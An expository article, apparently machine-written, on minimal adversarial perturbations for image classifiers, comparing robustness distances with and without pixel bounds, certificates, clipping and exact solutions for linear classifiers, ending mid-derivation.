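# Minimal adversarial perturbations with and without pixel bounds, and what robustness certificates say about each

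## Two distances from an image to the nearest misclassified input

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, for example one of the ten digits. Many classifiers are neural networks. Somebody who knows the network can make it return a wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that a person hardly sees the difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Researchers use the size of the smallest change that produces a wrong label as a standard measure of robustness, since a classifier is more fragile if a smaller change is enough.

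The smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image can be defined in two ways, depending on whether the altered input must still be an image, with every pixel between black and white, or can be any list of real numbers. The two definitions can give very different values for the same image and network.

### Images, scores and margins

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image of h by w pixels as a vector of hw brightness values, each scaled to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Two datasets are used very often in this field. MNIST contains handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, so each image has d = 784 pixel values. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has d = 3,072. The set of all valid images with d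 pixel values is the cube $[0,1]^d$, or "the box" for short.

Given an input x, the classifier computes one score for each class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and returns the class with the highest. Call that class c. The margin is its lead over the runner-up:

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x).$$

A perturbation δ, a vector added to x, changes the prediction once another class's score reaches that of c at x + δ. The margin alone does not determine how large δ must be, because it is measured in units of score, not brightness. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing any prediction.

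These formulas do not include the box constraint. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, which works for a pixel value of −0.1 as well as for 0.1.

### Measuring a perturbation

To call one perturbation smaller than another takes a norm, and the field uses several. For p ≥ 1 the general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^d |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The formula gives the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1 and the Euclidean length when p = 2. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute change, which is the l-infinity norm. Researchers also use l0, the number of pixels that change, although it isn't strictly a norm because halving a perturbation doesn't change its l0. For example, one perturbation of an MNIST image might brighten one pixel by 0.3 and darken another by 0.4, while a second might shift all 784 pixels by 0.1.

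| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, +0.3 and −0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All 784 pixels, 0.1 each | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The second perturbation is smaller in l-infinity but much larger in the other norms, so what an attacker will try depends on the choice of norm. Minimal l1 perturbations concentrate on few pixels, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, while minimal l-infinity perturbations change every pixel slightly and minimal l2 perturbations fall in between. In the survey *Security Matters*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) give a practical reason to prefer l-infinity in computer vision: the l2 norm accumulates over pixels and so depends on the resolution, while the largest change to any pixel does not. Carlini and Wagner do not name a best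 norm, since none matches human perception perfectly.

One more norm is needed, because it governs how quickly a score can fall. Suppose that a perturbation δ lowers the margin by $\langle w, \delta\rangle = \sum_i w_i\delta_i$, for some fixed vector of weights w. The most that a perturbation of norm 1 can achieve is the dual norm of w:

$$\|w\|_q = \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le 1} \langle w, \delta \rangle, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

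Suppose two pixels have weights w = (3, −4). If the l1 norm of δ can be at most 1, the attacker gains the most by changing only the second pixel, and the gain is 4, the l-infinity norm of w. If the l-infinity norm of δ can be at most 1, the attacker can change both pixels by 1, and the gain is 3 + 4 = 7, the l1 norm of w. If the l2 norm of δ can be at most 1, the largest gain is 5, the l2 norm of w. So the l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual.

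### The two distances

Both versions of the smallest change are minimisation problems, and they differ by a single condition:

$$\rho(x) = \min_{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^d} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta),$$

$$\rho_{\text{box}}(x) = \min_{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^d} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta) \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

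A tie between c and another class counts as a change here. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write the two distances as one problem with a constraint set C, which is either all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ or the box. Some authors, including Szegedy and colleagues and Carlini and Wagner, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class to one particular wrong class. The minimum of these distances over all wrong classes is the distance above.

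The unconstrained distance, ρ, is also called the worst-case distance because its minimum is taken over all real vectors, including those in which a pixel is darker than black or brighter than white. An attacker who faces any further restriction can do no better, so ρ never exceeds the box-constrained distance, ρ_box. The name "worst-case" can mislead, since the worst case for an attacker who can submit only images is ρ_box. If every image in the box gets the label c, ρ_box is infinite by convention.

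### Bounds from above and from below

Both distances are hard to compute for a sizeable neural network because of its non-linear units. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for ReLU networks, classes the verification of even simple properties of these networks as NP-complete. For every known algorithm, the running time on the hardest cases therefore grows very rapidly with network size. A sequel by the same researchers, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), includes adversarial robustness among these properties. Each ReLU is either on or off, and a naive search has to try every combination. The solver puts off most of these on-or-off choices, which let the researchers handle networks for an aircraft system with 300 ReLUs each. These networks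 were an order of magnitude larger than those handled in earlier work, but still tiny compared with an image classifier.

Even approximating the minimum distance is hard. Assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the minimum, where n measures the size of the problem, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Another approach is to divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change. But *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is also NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. A network without non-linear units such as ReLUs computes an affine map, and the usual verification questions become linear programs, which can be solved in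 polynomial time, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes.

Researchers bracket the minimum between an upper and a lower bound. An attack searches for an adversarial example, usually by following the gradients of the scores. If it finds a valid image with a different label, the norm of that perturbation is an upper bound on the box-constrained distance, though it may be far above the minimum. A failed attack gives no bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

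A certificate is a proof that no perturbation with a norm below a stated value, the certified radius, changes the prediction. The guarantee holds against every attack, including future ones. The certified radius is therefore a lower bound on a distance, and which of the two distances it bounds depends on the set of inputs that the proof covers.

The gap between the two kinds of bound can be large. Croce and colleagues computed both in the l2 norm for ordinarily trained MNIST networks, averaging over 1,000 test images. For a network with one hidden layer, the average lower bound was 0.34 and the average upper bound was 0.98. For a convolutional network, the averages were 0.04 and 1.03. The true average distance for the convolutional network could lie almost anywhere between those bounds, and the figures don't show whether the attack was weak or the proof was loose. Croce and colleagues could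 sometimes establish the exact minimum, but for the ordinarily trained one-hidden-layer network they did so for only 0.02% of the test images.

### How the box went in and out of the definition

Pixel bounds were part of the problem from the start. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r of smallest l2 norm such that the classifier gives x + r a chosen wrong label and x + r lies in $[0,1]^m$, where m is the number of pixel values. They called the exact computation hard, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weight until the label just flipped. They did this with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that keeps every variable between given limits. This produced an adversarial example close to the original for every sample they tried on every network they studied.

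Their MNIST results included linear classifiers, which were about as easy to fool as networks with hidden layers. The average distortion needed was 0.062 for the most lightly regularised linear model and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. These are root-mean-square changes per pixel, and multiplying them by √784 = 28 gives l2 norms of about 1.7 and 1.6. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) emphasised that linear models are vulnerable too, against the common view that adversarial examples are a flaw of deep networks in particular.

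Pixel bounds also complicate the problem for linear classifiers. Without them, the smallest l2 perturbation is the perpendicular from x to the plane on which two scores tie, and its length has a one-line formula. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses that formula to construct an attack. It defines the robustness of a classifier at x as the l2 norm of the smallest perturbation r that changes the label, with no constraint on x + r. The algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of the approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It was much faster than the method of Szegedy and colleagues and found slightly smaller perturbations. The paper also gives versions for other norms, with the dual norm in the denominator of the formula.

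DeepFool's published algorithm has no step that enforces pixel limits, but Croce and Hein describe the attack as stepping to the plane and then clipping, which replaces each value below 0 with 0 and each value above 1 with 1. Hein and Andriushchenko had already said the same of the main attacks in use by 2017. The definition no longer included the pixel limits, but in practice attacks tended to enforce them at the end as a correction.

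Carlini and Wagner restored the pixel range to the problem as a "box constraint", the term from optimisation theory, and Hein and Andriushchenko wrote it as a general constraint set C. The definition without a pixel range still remained in use. For example, the survey by Li and colleagues describes the attacker's goal as an input close to x with a different label, for a classifier defined on real-valued vectors.

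### One black pixel

A toy example shows what the missing condition can do. Take an image with two pixels, the first black ($x_1 = 0$) and the second light grey ($x_2 = 0.8$), and a classifier with two classes whose margin for the predicted class is

$$0.1 + x_1 + 0.2\,(x_2 - 0.8).$$

The margin at this image is 0.1. The first pixel has five times the weight of the second, so the smallest change in the l1 norm that brings the margin to zero is to lower the first pixel by 0.1, and the unconstrained distance is 0.1.

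But the first pixel is already black, and the smallest change that causes a misclassification would lower it from 0 to −0.1, which is not a valid pixel value. Clipping the perturbed vector to the valid range returns the pixel to 0, which restores the original image and its label. An attacker who must submit a valid image has to darken the second pixel instead, from 0.8 to 0.3. The box-constrained distance is therefore 0.5, five times the unconstrained distance of 0.1.

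The box-constrained distance can even be infinite. Suppose the second pixel starts at 0.4 and the formula is adjusted to keep the margin at 0.1. Darkening that pixel all the way to black then lowers the margin by only 0.08, and no two-pixel image gets the other label. The unconstrained distance is still 0.1. A certificate with a radius of 0.1 would be correct, and as tight as possible over real vectors, but it would give very little information about images.

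Real images have hundreds or thousands of pixels, so an attacker who can't push one pixel past its bound can usually change others instead, and the difference between the two distances may be large or negligible. MNIST digits, however, are white strokes on a black background, and most of their pixels are exactly at a bound. If a paper reports a robustness of 0.5 for a network on such images, readers need to know which of the two distances the number describes.

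## Which bounds carry over from one distance to the other

Since the unconstrained distance never exceeds the box-constrained distance, some bounds on one hold automatically for the other.

### A minimum over fewer candidates

To prove the order, collect all the perturbations that change the prediction at x in a set A, and those that also produce a valid image in a set A_box:

$$A = \{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^d : \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta)\}, \qquad A_{\text{box}} = \{\delta \in A : x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}.$$

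Every member of A_box is also a member of A, and a minimum over fewer candidates cannot be lower. Hence

$$\rho(x) = \min_{\delta \in A} \|\delta\|_p \;\le\; \min_{\delta \in A_{\text{box}}} \|\delta\|_p = \rho_{\text{box}}(x).$$

The proof makes no assumption about the classifier or the norm, so it also covers l0.

If ρ is finite, the two distances are equal exactly when at least one smallest perturbation over the real vectors leads to a valid image. Such a perturbation belongs to A_box and has norm ρ, so ρ_box can't be larger than ρ. Conversely, if the distances are equal, the smallest perturbation in A_box has norm ρ and is therefore also a smallest one in A. There can be several smallest perturbations, and only one of them has to lead to a valid image. For example, if a black pixel and a grey pixel have the same weight, an attacker who measures changes in l1 can darken the grey one instead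 of the black one without increasing the norm.

The two distances are equal if every pixel of x is at least ρ away from both 0 and 1. This is because no single pixel changes by more than the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm of the whole perturbation. For example, a perturbation of norm 0.1 cannot push a pixel with a value between 0.1 and 0.9 out of range. MNIST digits never meet this condition because their backgrounds are black, but their two distances may still be equal.

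At the other extreme, ρ_box can be infinite while ρ is small. Hein and Andriushchenko give algorithms for the box-constrained problem with a linear classifier, which return "no feasible solution" if the attacker cannot remove the whole margin even by pushing every useful pixel to its bound. With two classes, this proves that ρ_box is infinite, but ρ is still finite if at least one pixel affects the margin. So no finite k guarantees that ρ_box is at most k times ρ. For a neural network, the algorithms work on a linear approximation, so finding no solution does not prove that the network's ρ_box is infinite.

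An exact value of one distance may only bound the other. Croce and colleagues established exact minima for some images by using the fact that a ReLU network is affine on a region around x. If the nearest plane on which two scores tie is closer than the edge of that region, the distance to the plane is the exact minimum. Their formula for that distance omits the pixel bounds, so it gives ρ exactly but only a lower bound on ρ_box, unless the nearest point on the plane satisfies those bounds.

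*FormuEvo* (2026), a paper on efficient formulations of optimisation problems, includes an exact search for the minimum l1 distance to an input that receives one chosen wrong label, with every pixel of that input confined to [0,1]. The smallest of these distances over all wrong labels equals ρ_box and is an upper bound on ρ.

### What each kind of evidence proves

Certificates and attacks each come in two versions, one for all real vectors and one for images.

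| Evidence | Unconstrained distance ρ | Box-constrained distance ρ_box |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate with radius r over all real vectors | at least r | at least r |
| Certificate with radius r over images only | no general bound | at least r |
| Adversarial vector of norm s outside the box | at most s | no bound |
| Adversarial image of norm s | at most s | at most s |

A certificate that covers all real vectors within r of x also covers the valid images among them, so it still holds when pixel bounds are imposed, though its radius may be smaller than necessary. For instance, the theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko divides the margin by the fastest rate at which the margin can change anywhere in a norm ball around x. They note that one can instead take this maximum rate over the intersection of the ball and the box of allowed pixel values. This can't increase the maximum, so the radius stays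 the same or grows, but the guarantee then applies only inside the box.

*Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) also derives one certificate for unconstrained inputs and another for inputs confined to a hypercube.

A certificate over images bounds ρ only as far as the norm ball around x stays inside the box. If every pixel is at least t away from 0 and 1, all vectors within t of x are images, so ρ is at least the smaller of r and t. If even one pixel is fully black or white, t is zero and the bound reduces to ρ ≥ 0, which always holds.

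The serious mistake is to compare an out-of-range attack with a certificate over images. Take the two-pixel image from the previous section, with a black first pixel, an unconstrained l1 distance of 0.1 and a box-constrained distance of 0.5. An attack that ignores the box can return a perturbation of norm 0.1, while a good certificate over images might have a radius of 0.45. Both results are correct, because the certificate covers only images and the attack's perturbed point is outside the pixel range. Someone who overlooks this may think the attack refutes the certificate and look for an error in the proof.

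The mistake is harder to notice when the numbers don't contradict each other. Suppose the certificate over images has a radius of 0.09. It looks almost tight next to an attack at 0.1, but its radius is less than a fifth of the true box-constrained distance.

The same mistake can occur in procedures that combine attacks and proofs. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) starts from an adversarial input found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and sets a range from zero to that input's distance from x. A verifier then narrows the range until it finds the minimum. Carlini and Wagner's attack enforces the pixel bounds, so the starting distance is a valid upper bound with or without them. Suppose instead that the starting input lay outside the box and the verifier searched only images. In the two-pixel example, the verifier would find no adversarial image at any distance below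 0.1, so the range would shrink to 0.1, although the nearest adversarial image is at 0.5.

The opposite pairing, a certificate over all real vectors with an attack that returns valid images, can never produce a false contradiction. With r for the certified radius and s for the norm of the adversarial image, r ≤ ρ ≤ ρ_box ≤ s, and the gap between the two results has three parts:

$$s - r = (\rho - r) + (\rho_{\text{box}} - \rho) + (s - \rho_{\text{box}}).$$

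When a lower bound is proved without pixel bounds and an upper bound comes from an attack that respects them, the gap between the two has three parts: the looseness of the proof, the weakness of the attack, and the difference between the minimal distances with and without pixel bounds. Better proofs or attacks of the same kinds cannot remove the third part. Hein and Andriushchenko proved lower bounds over full l2 balls and checked how tight they were against upper bounds from a box-constrained attack. Part of any gap they found may therefore come from the pixel bounds rather than from either method.

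The name of an attack doesn't determine whether a given program solves the problem with pixel bounds or without them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which summarises a benchmark of 102 attacks on nine networks, reports significant differences in performance between implementations of the same attack in different software libraries. It advises practitioners to audit an implementation before they use it. That audit should cover whether the code enforces the pixel bounds, and at what point.

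### Clip first, then classify

There is a simple way to make the two distances equal, which is to clip every input before classification. Write clip(z) for the vector whose i-th entry is min(max(z_i, 0), 1). If x is an image, clipping never moves a vector z further from x. It is enough to look at one pixel at a time:

- If z_i is between 0 and 1, clipping leaves it alone.
- If z_i is above 1, clipping lowers it to 1. Since x_i is at most 1, the pixel moves towards x_i and does not pass it.
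- If z_i is below 0, clipping raises it to 0. Since x_i is at least 0, the pixel again moves towards x_i and does not pass it.

If x is in the box, then $|\text{clip}(z)_i - x_i| \le |z_i - x_i|$ for every pixel. Clipping therefore cannot increase the l1, l2 or l-infinity distance from x, because these norms cannot grow when the absolute value of every entry shrinks or stays the same. The l0 distance cannot grow either, because a pixel that already equals x_i is in range and keeps its value. If x were outside the box, with x_i = 1.2 for example, clipping would change a pixel that had equaled x_i.

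*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses a case of this result for the l1 norm. Earlier attacks moved a candidate to the nearest point in the l1 ball and then clipped it to the box. The paper proves that the resulting point always lies in both the ball and the box, but it is not always the best point there, which made those attacks weaker than they could have been.

Now let g be the classifier that clips its input and then applies f, so that g(z) = f(clip(z)). Then for every image x,

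$$\rho(x; g) = \rho_{\text{box}}(x; f).$$

Two inequalities prove this. Clipping leaves an image unchanged, so any image that fools f also fools g at the same distance, and ρ(x; g) is at most ρ_box(x; f). Conversely, if a real vector z fools g, then clip(z) is an image that fools f and is no further from x than z is, so ρ_box(x; f) is at most ρ(x; g). If no image fools f, then no real vector fools g, and both distances are infinite.

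A radius-r certificate for f over images is therefore also a radius-r certificate for g over all real vectors. Clipping doesn't affect accuracy, because f and g agree on every image.

Clipping can be written with ReLUs, since clip(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) for a single pixel value t. A verifier that handles ReLU networks over all real vectors could therefore compute ρ_box exactly if we put this layer in front of the network. But the layer would add 2 × 784 = 1,568 ReLUs for an MNIST image, and restricting the input variables to [0,1] directly, as *FormuEvo* does, takes much less computation.

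Attackers can use the same construction. Carlini and Wagner describe a method that puts the clipping inside the function it minimises, which amounts to an unconstrained attack on g.

A certificate can also include preprocessing steps other than clipping. Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) study a classifier that projects its input onto a low-dimensional approximation of the data and then classifies the result, and they derive certified regions for the two steps together.

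### Why a clipped attack may fail

The clipping result concerns distances and doesn't guarantee that the original classifier f gives clip(z) the same label as z. In the two-pixel example, clipping the adversarial vector restored the original image.

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) reports a test of the l1 version of DeepFool, which ignores pixel limits, on VGG-16, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. The attack fooled the network on almost 100% of the images while changing only 0.037% of the pixels on average. After the perturbed images were clipped to the valid pixel range, the success rate fell to 13%. Clipping at every iteration instead of once at the end did not help.

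Their explanation is that clipping one of the few large changes in an l1 attack can remove much of the total effect. They expect clipping to have little effect on l2 and l-infinity perturbations, which are spread more widely. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) offers some indirect support for this. It uses distances found by DeepFool to predict networks' test accuracy, and clipping made little difference to how well the ordinary distances predicted it. However, that result concerns the ranking of networks, so the individual distances could still have changed.

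The clipped attack's failure on 87% of the images doesn't show that the network is robust on them. An out-of-range vector that loses its effect when clipped gives no upper bound on ρ_box, but another image may fool the network at only a slightly greater distance. Finding such an image requires a search inside the box.

### A ranking that reverses

Researchers often use robustness figures to choose between classifiers, and the choice can depend on which distance they use. The table compares two classifiers that give the earlier image, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, the same label with the same margin of 0.1. Classifier P is from the earlier example, and classifier Q ignores the first pixel. All distances are in the l1 norm.

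| Classifier | Margin | ρ | ρ_box |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 + x₁ + 0.2 (x₂ − 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.1 + 0.4 (x₂ − 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Q is two and a half times as robust as P over real vectors, but P is twice as robust as Q over images. P is most sensitive to darkening the first pixel, which an attacker cannot darken any further in a valid image. Q's smallest perturbation darkens the second pixel from 0.8 to 0.55, which is valid. The order also reverses in l2 and l-infinity, where P's unconstrained distance is slightly below 0.1 and P's distance over images and both of Q's distances stay the same.

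Better certificates would not prevent the wrong choice here. Even someone who knew the exact unconstrained distances for both classifiers would choose Q, although Q is easier to fool for an attacker who can submit only images with valid pixel values.

Some comparisons between classifiers hold for both distances. Suppose Q has a certificate over all real vectors whose radius exceeds the norm of the perturbation in a known adversarial image for P. Then both of Q's distances are above that norm and both of P's are at or below it, so Q is more robust on either definition. This test requires a wide gap between the classifiers, and many comparisons in practice will not pass it.

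### Do inputs outside the box matter?

If the two distances can rank classifiers differently, it matters which one describes a real threat. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, hold that an adversarial example has to be an image, since otherwise "one can trivially detect it". Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows:

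1. An input is valid exactly when every pixel lies between 0 and 1.
2. A program can test this with two comparisons per pixel, so whoever runs the classifier can reject an invalid input or clip it.
3. A rejected input gets no label, and hence no wrong label. A clipped input is an image by the time it reaches the classifier.
4. The classifier therefore labels nothing but images, and ρ_box is the distance that matters.

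On this view, a certificate over all real vectors has a smaller radius than it could have, because it also covers inputs that never reach the classifier. Voracek and Hein therefore derive larger l1 certificates for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label.

An operator could easily add a check that rejects or clips inputs with out-of-range pixel values, but the pipeline may not have one. Without such a check, the classifier will label inputs that a certificate over images does not cover.

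Some attackers can also bypass the image file. An ordinary image file can't store a pixel darker than black, but the network reads an array of numbers (its input tensor), and an attacker who can write to that array can put any number in it. This may happen when a service accepts arrays directly, or when the attacker controls the software between the camera and the network. Even without an attacker, a faulty sensor may well produce values outside the normal range, and Hein and Andriushchenko want guarantees that also hold for noise and sensor failure.

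Making clipping the model's first operation resolves these objections, because it then doesn't matter whether the rest of the pipeline clips the input or who wrote the array. This model is g, and every certificate for f over images holds for g over all real vectors. Clipping also corrects harmless inputs that a strict check would reject. For example, some methods of resizing a photograph produce values slightly outside the pixel range at sharp edges.

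For images, this reply is convincing if the clipping layer is in the deployed model and not only in the researchers' evaluation code. The layer also has to clip at the right values, since many models take rescaled pixel values. Without such a layer, a certificate over images does not guarantee protection against someone who can write to the input array.

The reply does not help when inputs have no natural bounds. The size of a payment and the number of bytes in a network connection, for example, have no fixed maximum like that of a pixel value. An operator could impose a limit, but clipping at that limit might change legitimate inputs, whereas clipping to the pixel range never changes a valid image. In these cases the unconstrained distance may be the only one available.

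Other inputs must obey rules more complicated than a range for each feature, and the evidence that such rules protect a classifier is mixed. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) learned the rules from data, constructed adversarial examples and then projected them onto the valid inputs. In one experiment, this restored the model's accuracy by 34%. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) instead built attacks that follow the rules during the search, and these caused misclassification rates above 95%. Even an attacker who could alter only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time. The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement, since adversarial examples that are made valid only afterwards can stop working, as happened on VGG-16.

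The clipping proof doesn't extend to such rules either, because it treats each pixel separately. Suppose an input has two features and is valid only if the second is half the first. Start from the valid input (0, 0) and perturb it to (1, 1), at an l-infinity distance of 1. Projecting (1, 1) to the nearest valid input in Euclidean distance gives (1.2, 0.6), at an l-infinity distance of 1.2 from the start. A certificate over valid inputs with a radius of 1.1 would not cover that point, so applying this projection before the classifier would not extend the certificate to all real vectors within 1.1 of the start.

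## The exact distances for a linear classifier

Both distances are easy to compute for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values plus constants. The unconstrained distance has a one-line formula, and the box-constrained distance requires a sort and one pass through the pixels.

### The formula without pixel bounds

With two classes, the margin of a linear classifier has the same gradient w at every input, so a perturbation δ changes a margin of m to $m + \langle w, \delta\rangle$. The entry $w_i$ is how much the margin changes per unit increase in the brightness of pixel i. The prediction changes once $\langle w, \delta\rangle \le -m$.

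Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can lower the margin:

$$|\langle w, \delta\rangle| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

This follows from the definition of the dual norm if we rescale δ to norm 1. Any δ that changes the prediction therefore satisfies

$$m \le -\langle w,\delta\rangle \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{m}{\|w\|_q}.$$

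So far this is only a lower bound. It is the exact distance if some perturbation attains it, and for p > 1 this one does:

$$\delta_i = -\,\frac{m}{\|w\|_q^q}\;\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,|w_i|^{q-1}.$$

Multiplying each entry by $w_i$ and summing gives exactly −m, and the norm is $m/\|w\|_q$ because p(q − 1) = q. In the l2 norm, each pixel changes in proportion to its weight, while in l-infinity, where q = 1, every pixel with a non-zero weight changes by the same amount. The formula does not cover l1, where a minimal perturbation puts the whole change on a pixel with the largest absolute weight.

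The closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm predates the study of adversarial examples. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used it to place a plane between two sets of points. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, use the direction of this projection to attack systems that pick one of several classifiers at random for each input. Hein and Andriushchenko obtain the distance as a special case of their theorem, whose bound is exact for a linear classifier because the margin changes at the same rate everywhere.

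With more than two classes, each rival class has its own weight vector and trails the predicted class by its own margin, and the distance is the smallest of the resulting ratios. The class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest. Suppose class A trails by 1 and its weight vector has an l2 norm of 2, while class B trails by 1.5 and its vector has a norm of 5. Class A is at distance 0.5 and class B is at distance 0.3, so B is nearer even though its score is lower.

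### A four-pixel image

Take the image x = (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5), with one black pixel, one dark grey pixel and two mid-grey ones. The classifier has two classes, and the margin of the predicted class at an input z is

$$2.4 + 4z_1 + 3z_2 - 2z_3 - z_4.$$

At x the margin is 1.5, and its gradient is w = (4, 3, −2, −1). An attacker wants to darken pixels 1 and 2 and brighten pixels 3 and 4. Without pixel bounds, the formula gives these distances:

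| Norm | Dual norm of w | Unconstrained distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 0.15 | (−0.15, −0.15, +0.15, +0.15) |
| l2 | √30 ≈ 5.48 | 0.274 | (−0.2, −0.15, +0.1, +0.05) |
| l1 | 4 | 0.375 | (−0.375, 0, 0, 0) |

Each of these perturbations lowers the margin by exactly 1.5, but none produces a valid image, because each darkens pixel 1, which is already black.

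After clipping, none of the three perturbations changes the label. The l-infinity perturbation produces the vector (−0.15, 0.05, 0.65, 0.65), which clipping changes to (0, 0.05, 0.65, 0.65). This undoes the change to pixel 1, which accounted for 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 of the fall in the margin. The other three pixels lower the margin by 0.45 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.9, so a margin of 0.6 remains. The clipped l2 perturbation lowers the margin by only 0.7, and clipping removes the l1 perturbation entirely.

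### The smallest perturbation inside the box

The box-constrained problem is simpler when written in terms of how far each pixel moves. Let $a_i = |w_i|$ be the size of pixel $i$'s weight, and let $r_i$ be the pixel's range, the distance it can move in the harmful direction before it reaches a bound. The range is $x_i$ if the weight is positive, because the attacker then darkens the pixel, and $1 - x_i$ if the weight is negative. In the example, the ranges are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5.

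An attacker never needs to move a pixel in the other direction, because undoing such a move lowers the margin and cannot increase the norm. So it is enough to choose the distances $s_i$ that the pixels move in the harmful direction:

$$\min_s \|s\|_p \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_i a_i s_i \ge m \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le s_i \le r_i.$$

The solution has a different shape in each norm.

The **l-infinity** norm is the size of the largest move, so once one pixel has moved by t, the others can move by up to t without increasing it. Every pixel with a non-zero weight therefore moves by t, or by its whole range if that is smaller, so $s_i = \min(t, r_i)$. In the example, pixel 1 cannot move. If the other three could move freely, they would need t = 1.5/6 = 0.25, but pixel 2 stops at 0.2. It contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and pixels 3 and 4 have to supply the remaining 0.9 with a combined weight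 of 3, so t = 0.9/3 = 0.3.

**l2.** The pixels move in proportion to their weights, up to their ranges: $s_i = \min(\lambda a_i, r_i)$ for some number λ. If one of two pixels that are still free to move had moved further relative to its weight, moving it back slightly and the other forward could keep the margin the same while reducing the sum of squares. In the example, pixel 2 again stops at 0.2. Pixels 3 and 4 must supply 0.9, which requires (2² + 1²)λ = 0.9, so λ = 0.18 and they move by 0.36 and 0.18.

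Under the **l1** norm, every unit of movement adds the same amount to the distance, so the attacker moves the pixel with the largest weight as far as its range allows, then goes on to the next largest. In the example, pixel 1 has the largest weight but no range. Pixel 2 moves by 0.2, which lowers the margin by 0.6. The remaining 0.9 comes from pixel 3, which has a weight of 2 and so moves by 0.45. Pixel 4 does not move.

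| Norm | Smallest valid perturbation | Resulting image | Box-constrained distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0, −0.2, +0.3, +0.3) | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.30 |
| l2 | (0, −0.2, +0.36, +0.18) | (0, 0, 0.86, 0.68) | 0.449 |
| l1 | (0, −0.2, +0.45, 0) | (0, 0, 0.95, 0.5) | 0.65 |

In this example, the pixel bounds double the l-infinity distance and multiply the l2 and l1 distances by about 1.64 and 1.73. The whole increase comes from pixels 1 and 2, which have the largest weights and the shortest ranges.

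### One unknown number instead of d

If we knew which pixels end up at their bounds, we could finish the calculation by applying the unconstrained formula to the other pixels. Finding that set is difficult because d pixels have $2^d$ subsets. Hein and Andriushchenko avoid the search by solving the dual problem, which has a single unknown.

For l2, replace the requirement to remove the whole margin with a penalty of λ per unit of margin left over:

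$$L(s,\lambda) = \tfrac12\sum_i s_i^2 + \lambda\Big(m - \sum_i a_i s_i\Big), \qquad 0 \le s_i \le r_i.$$

It is convenient to minimise half the squared norm, which has the same minimiser as the norm. For a fixed λ, no term involves two pixels, so each pixel has its own small problem with the solution $s_i(\lambda) = \min(\lambda a_i, r_i)$. The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that makes the minimum of L as large as possible. When an adversarial image exists, this is a λ at which the pixels together lower the margin by exactly m:

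$$G(\lambda) = \sum_i a_i \min(\lambda a_i,\, r_i) = m.$$

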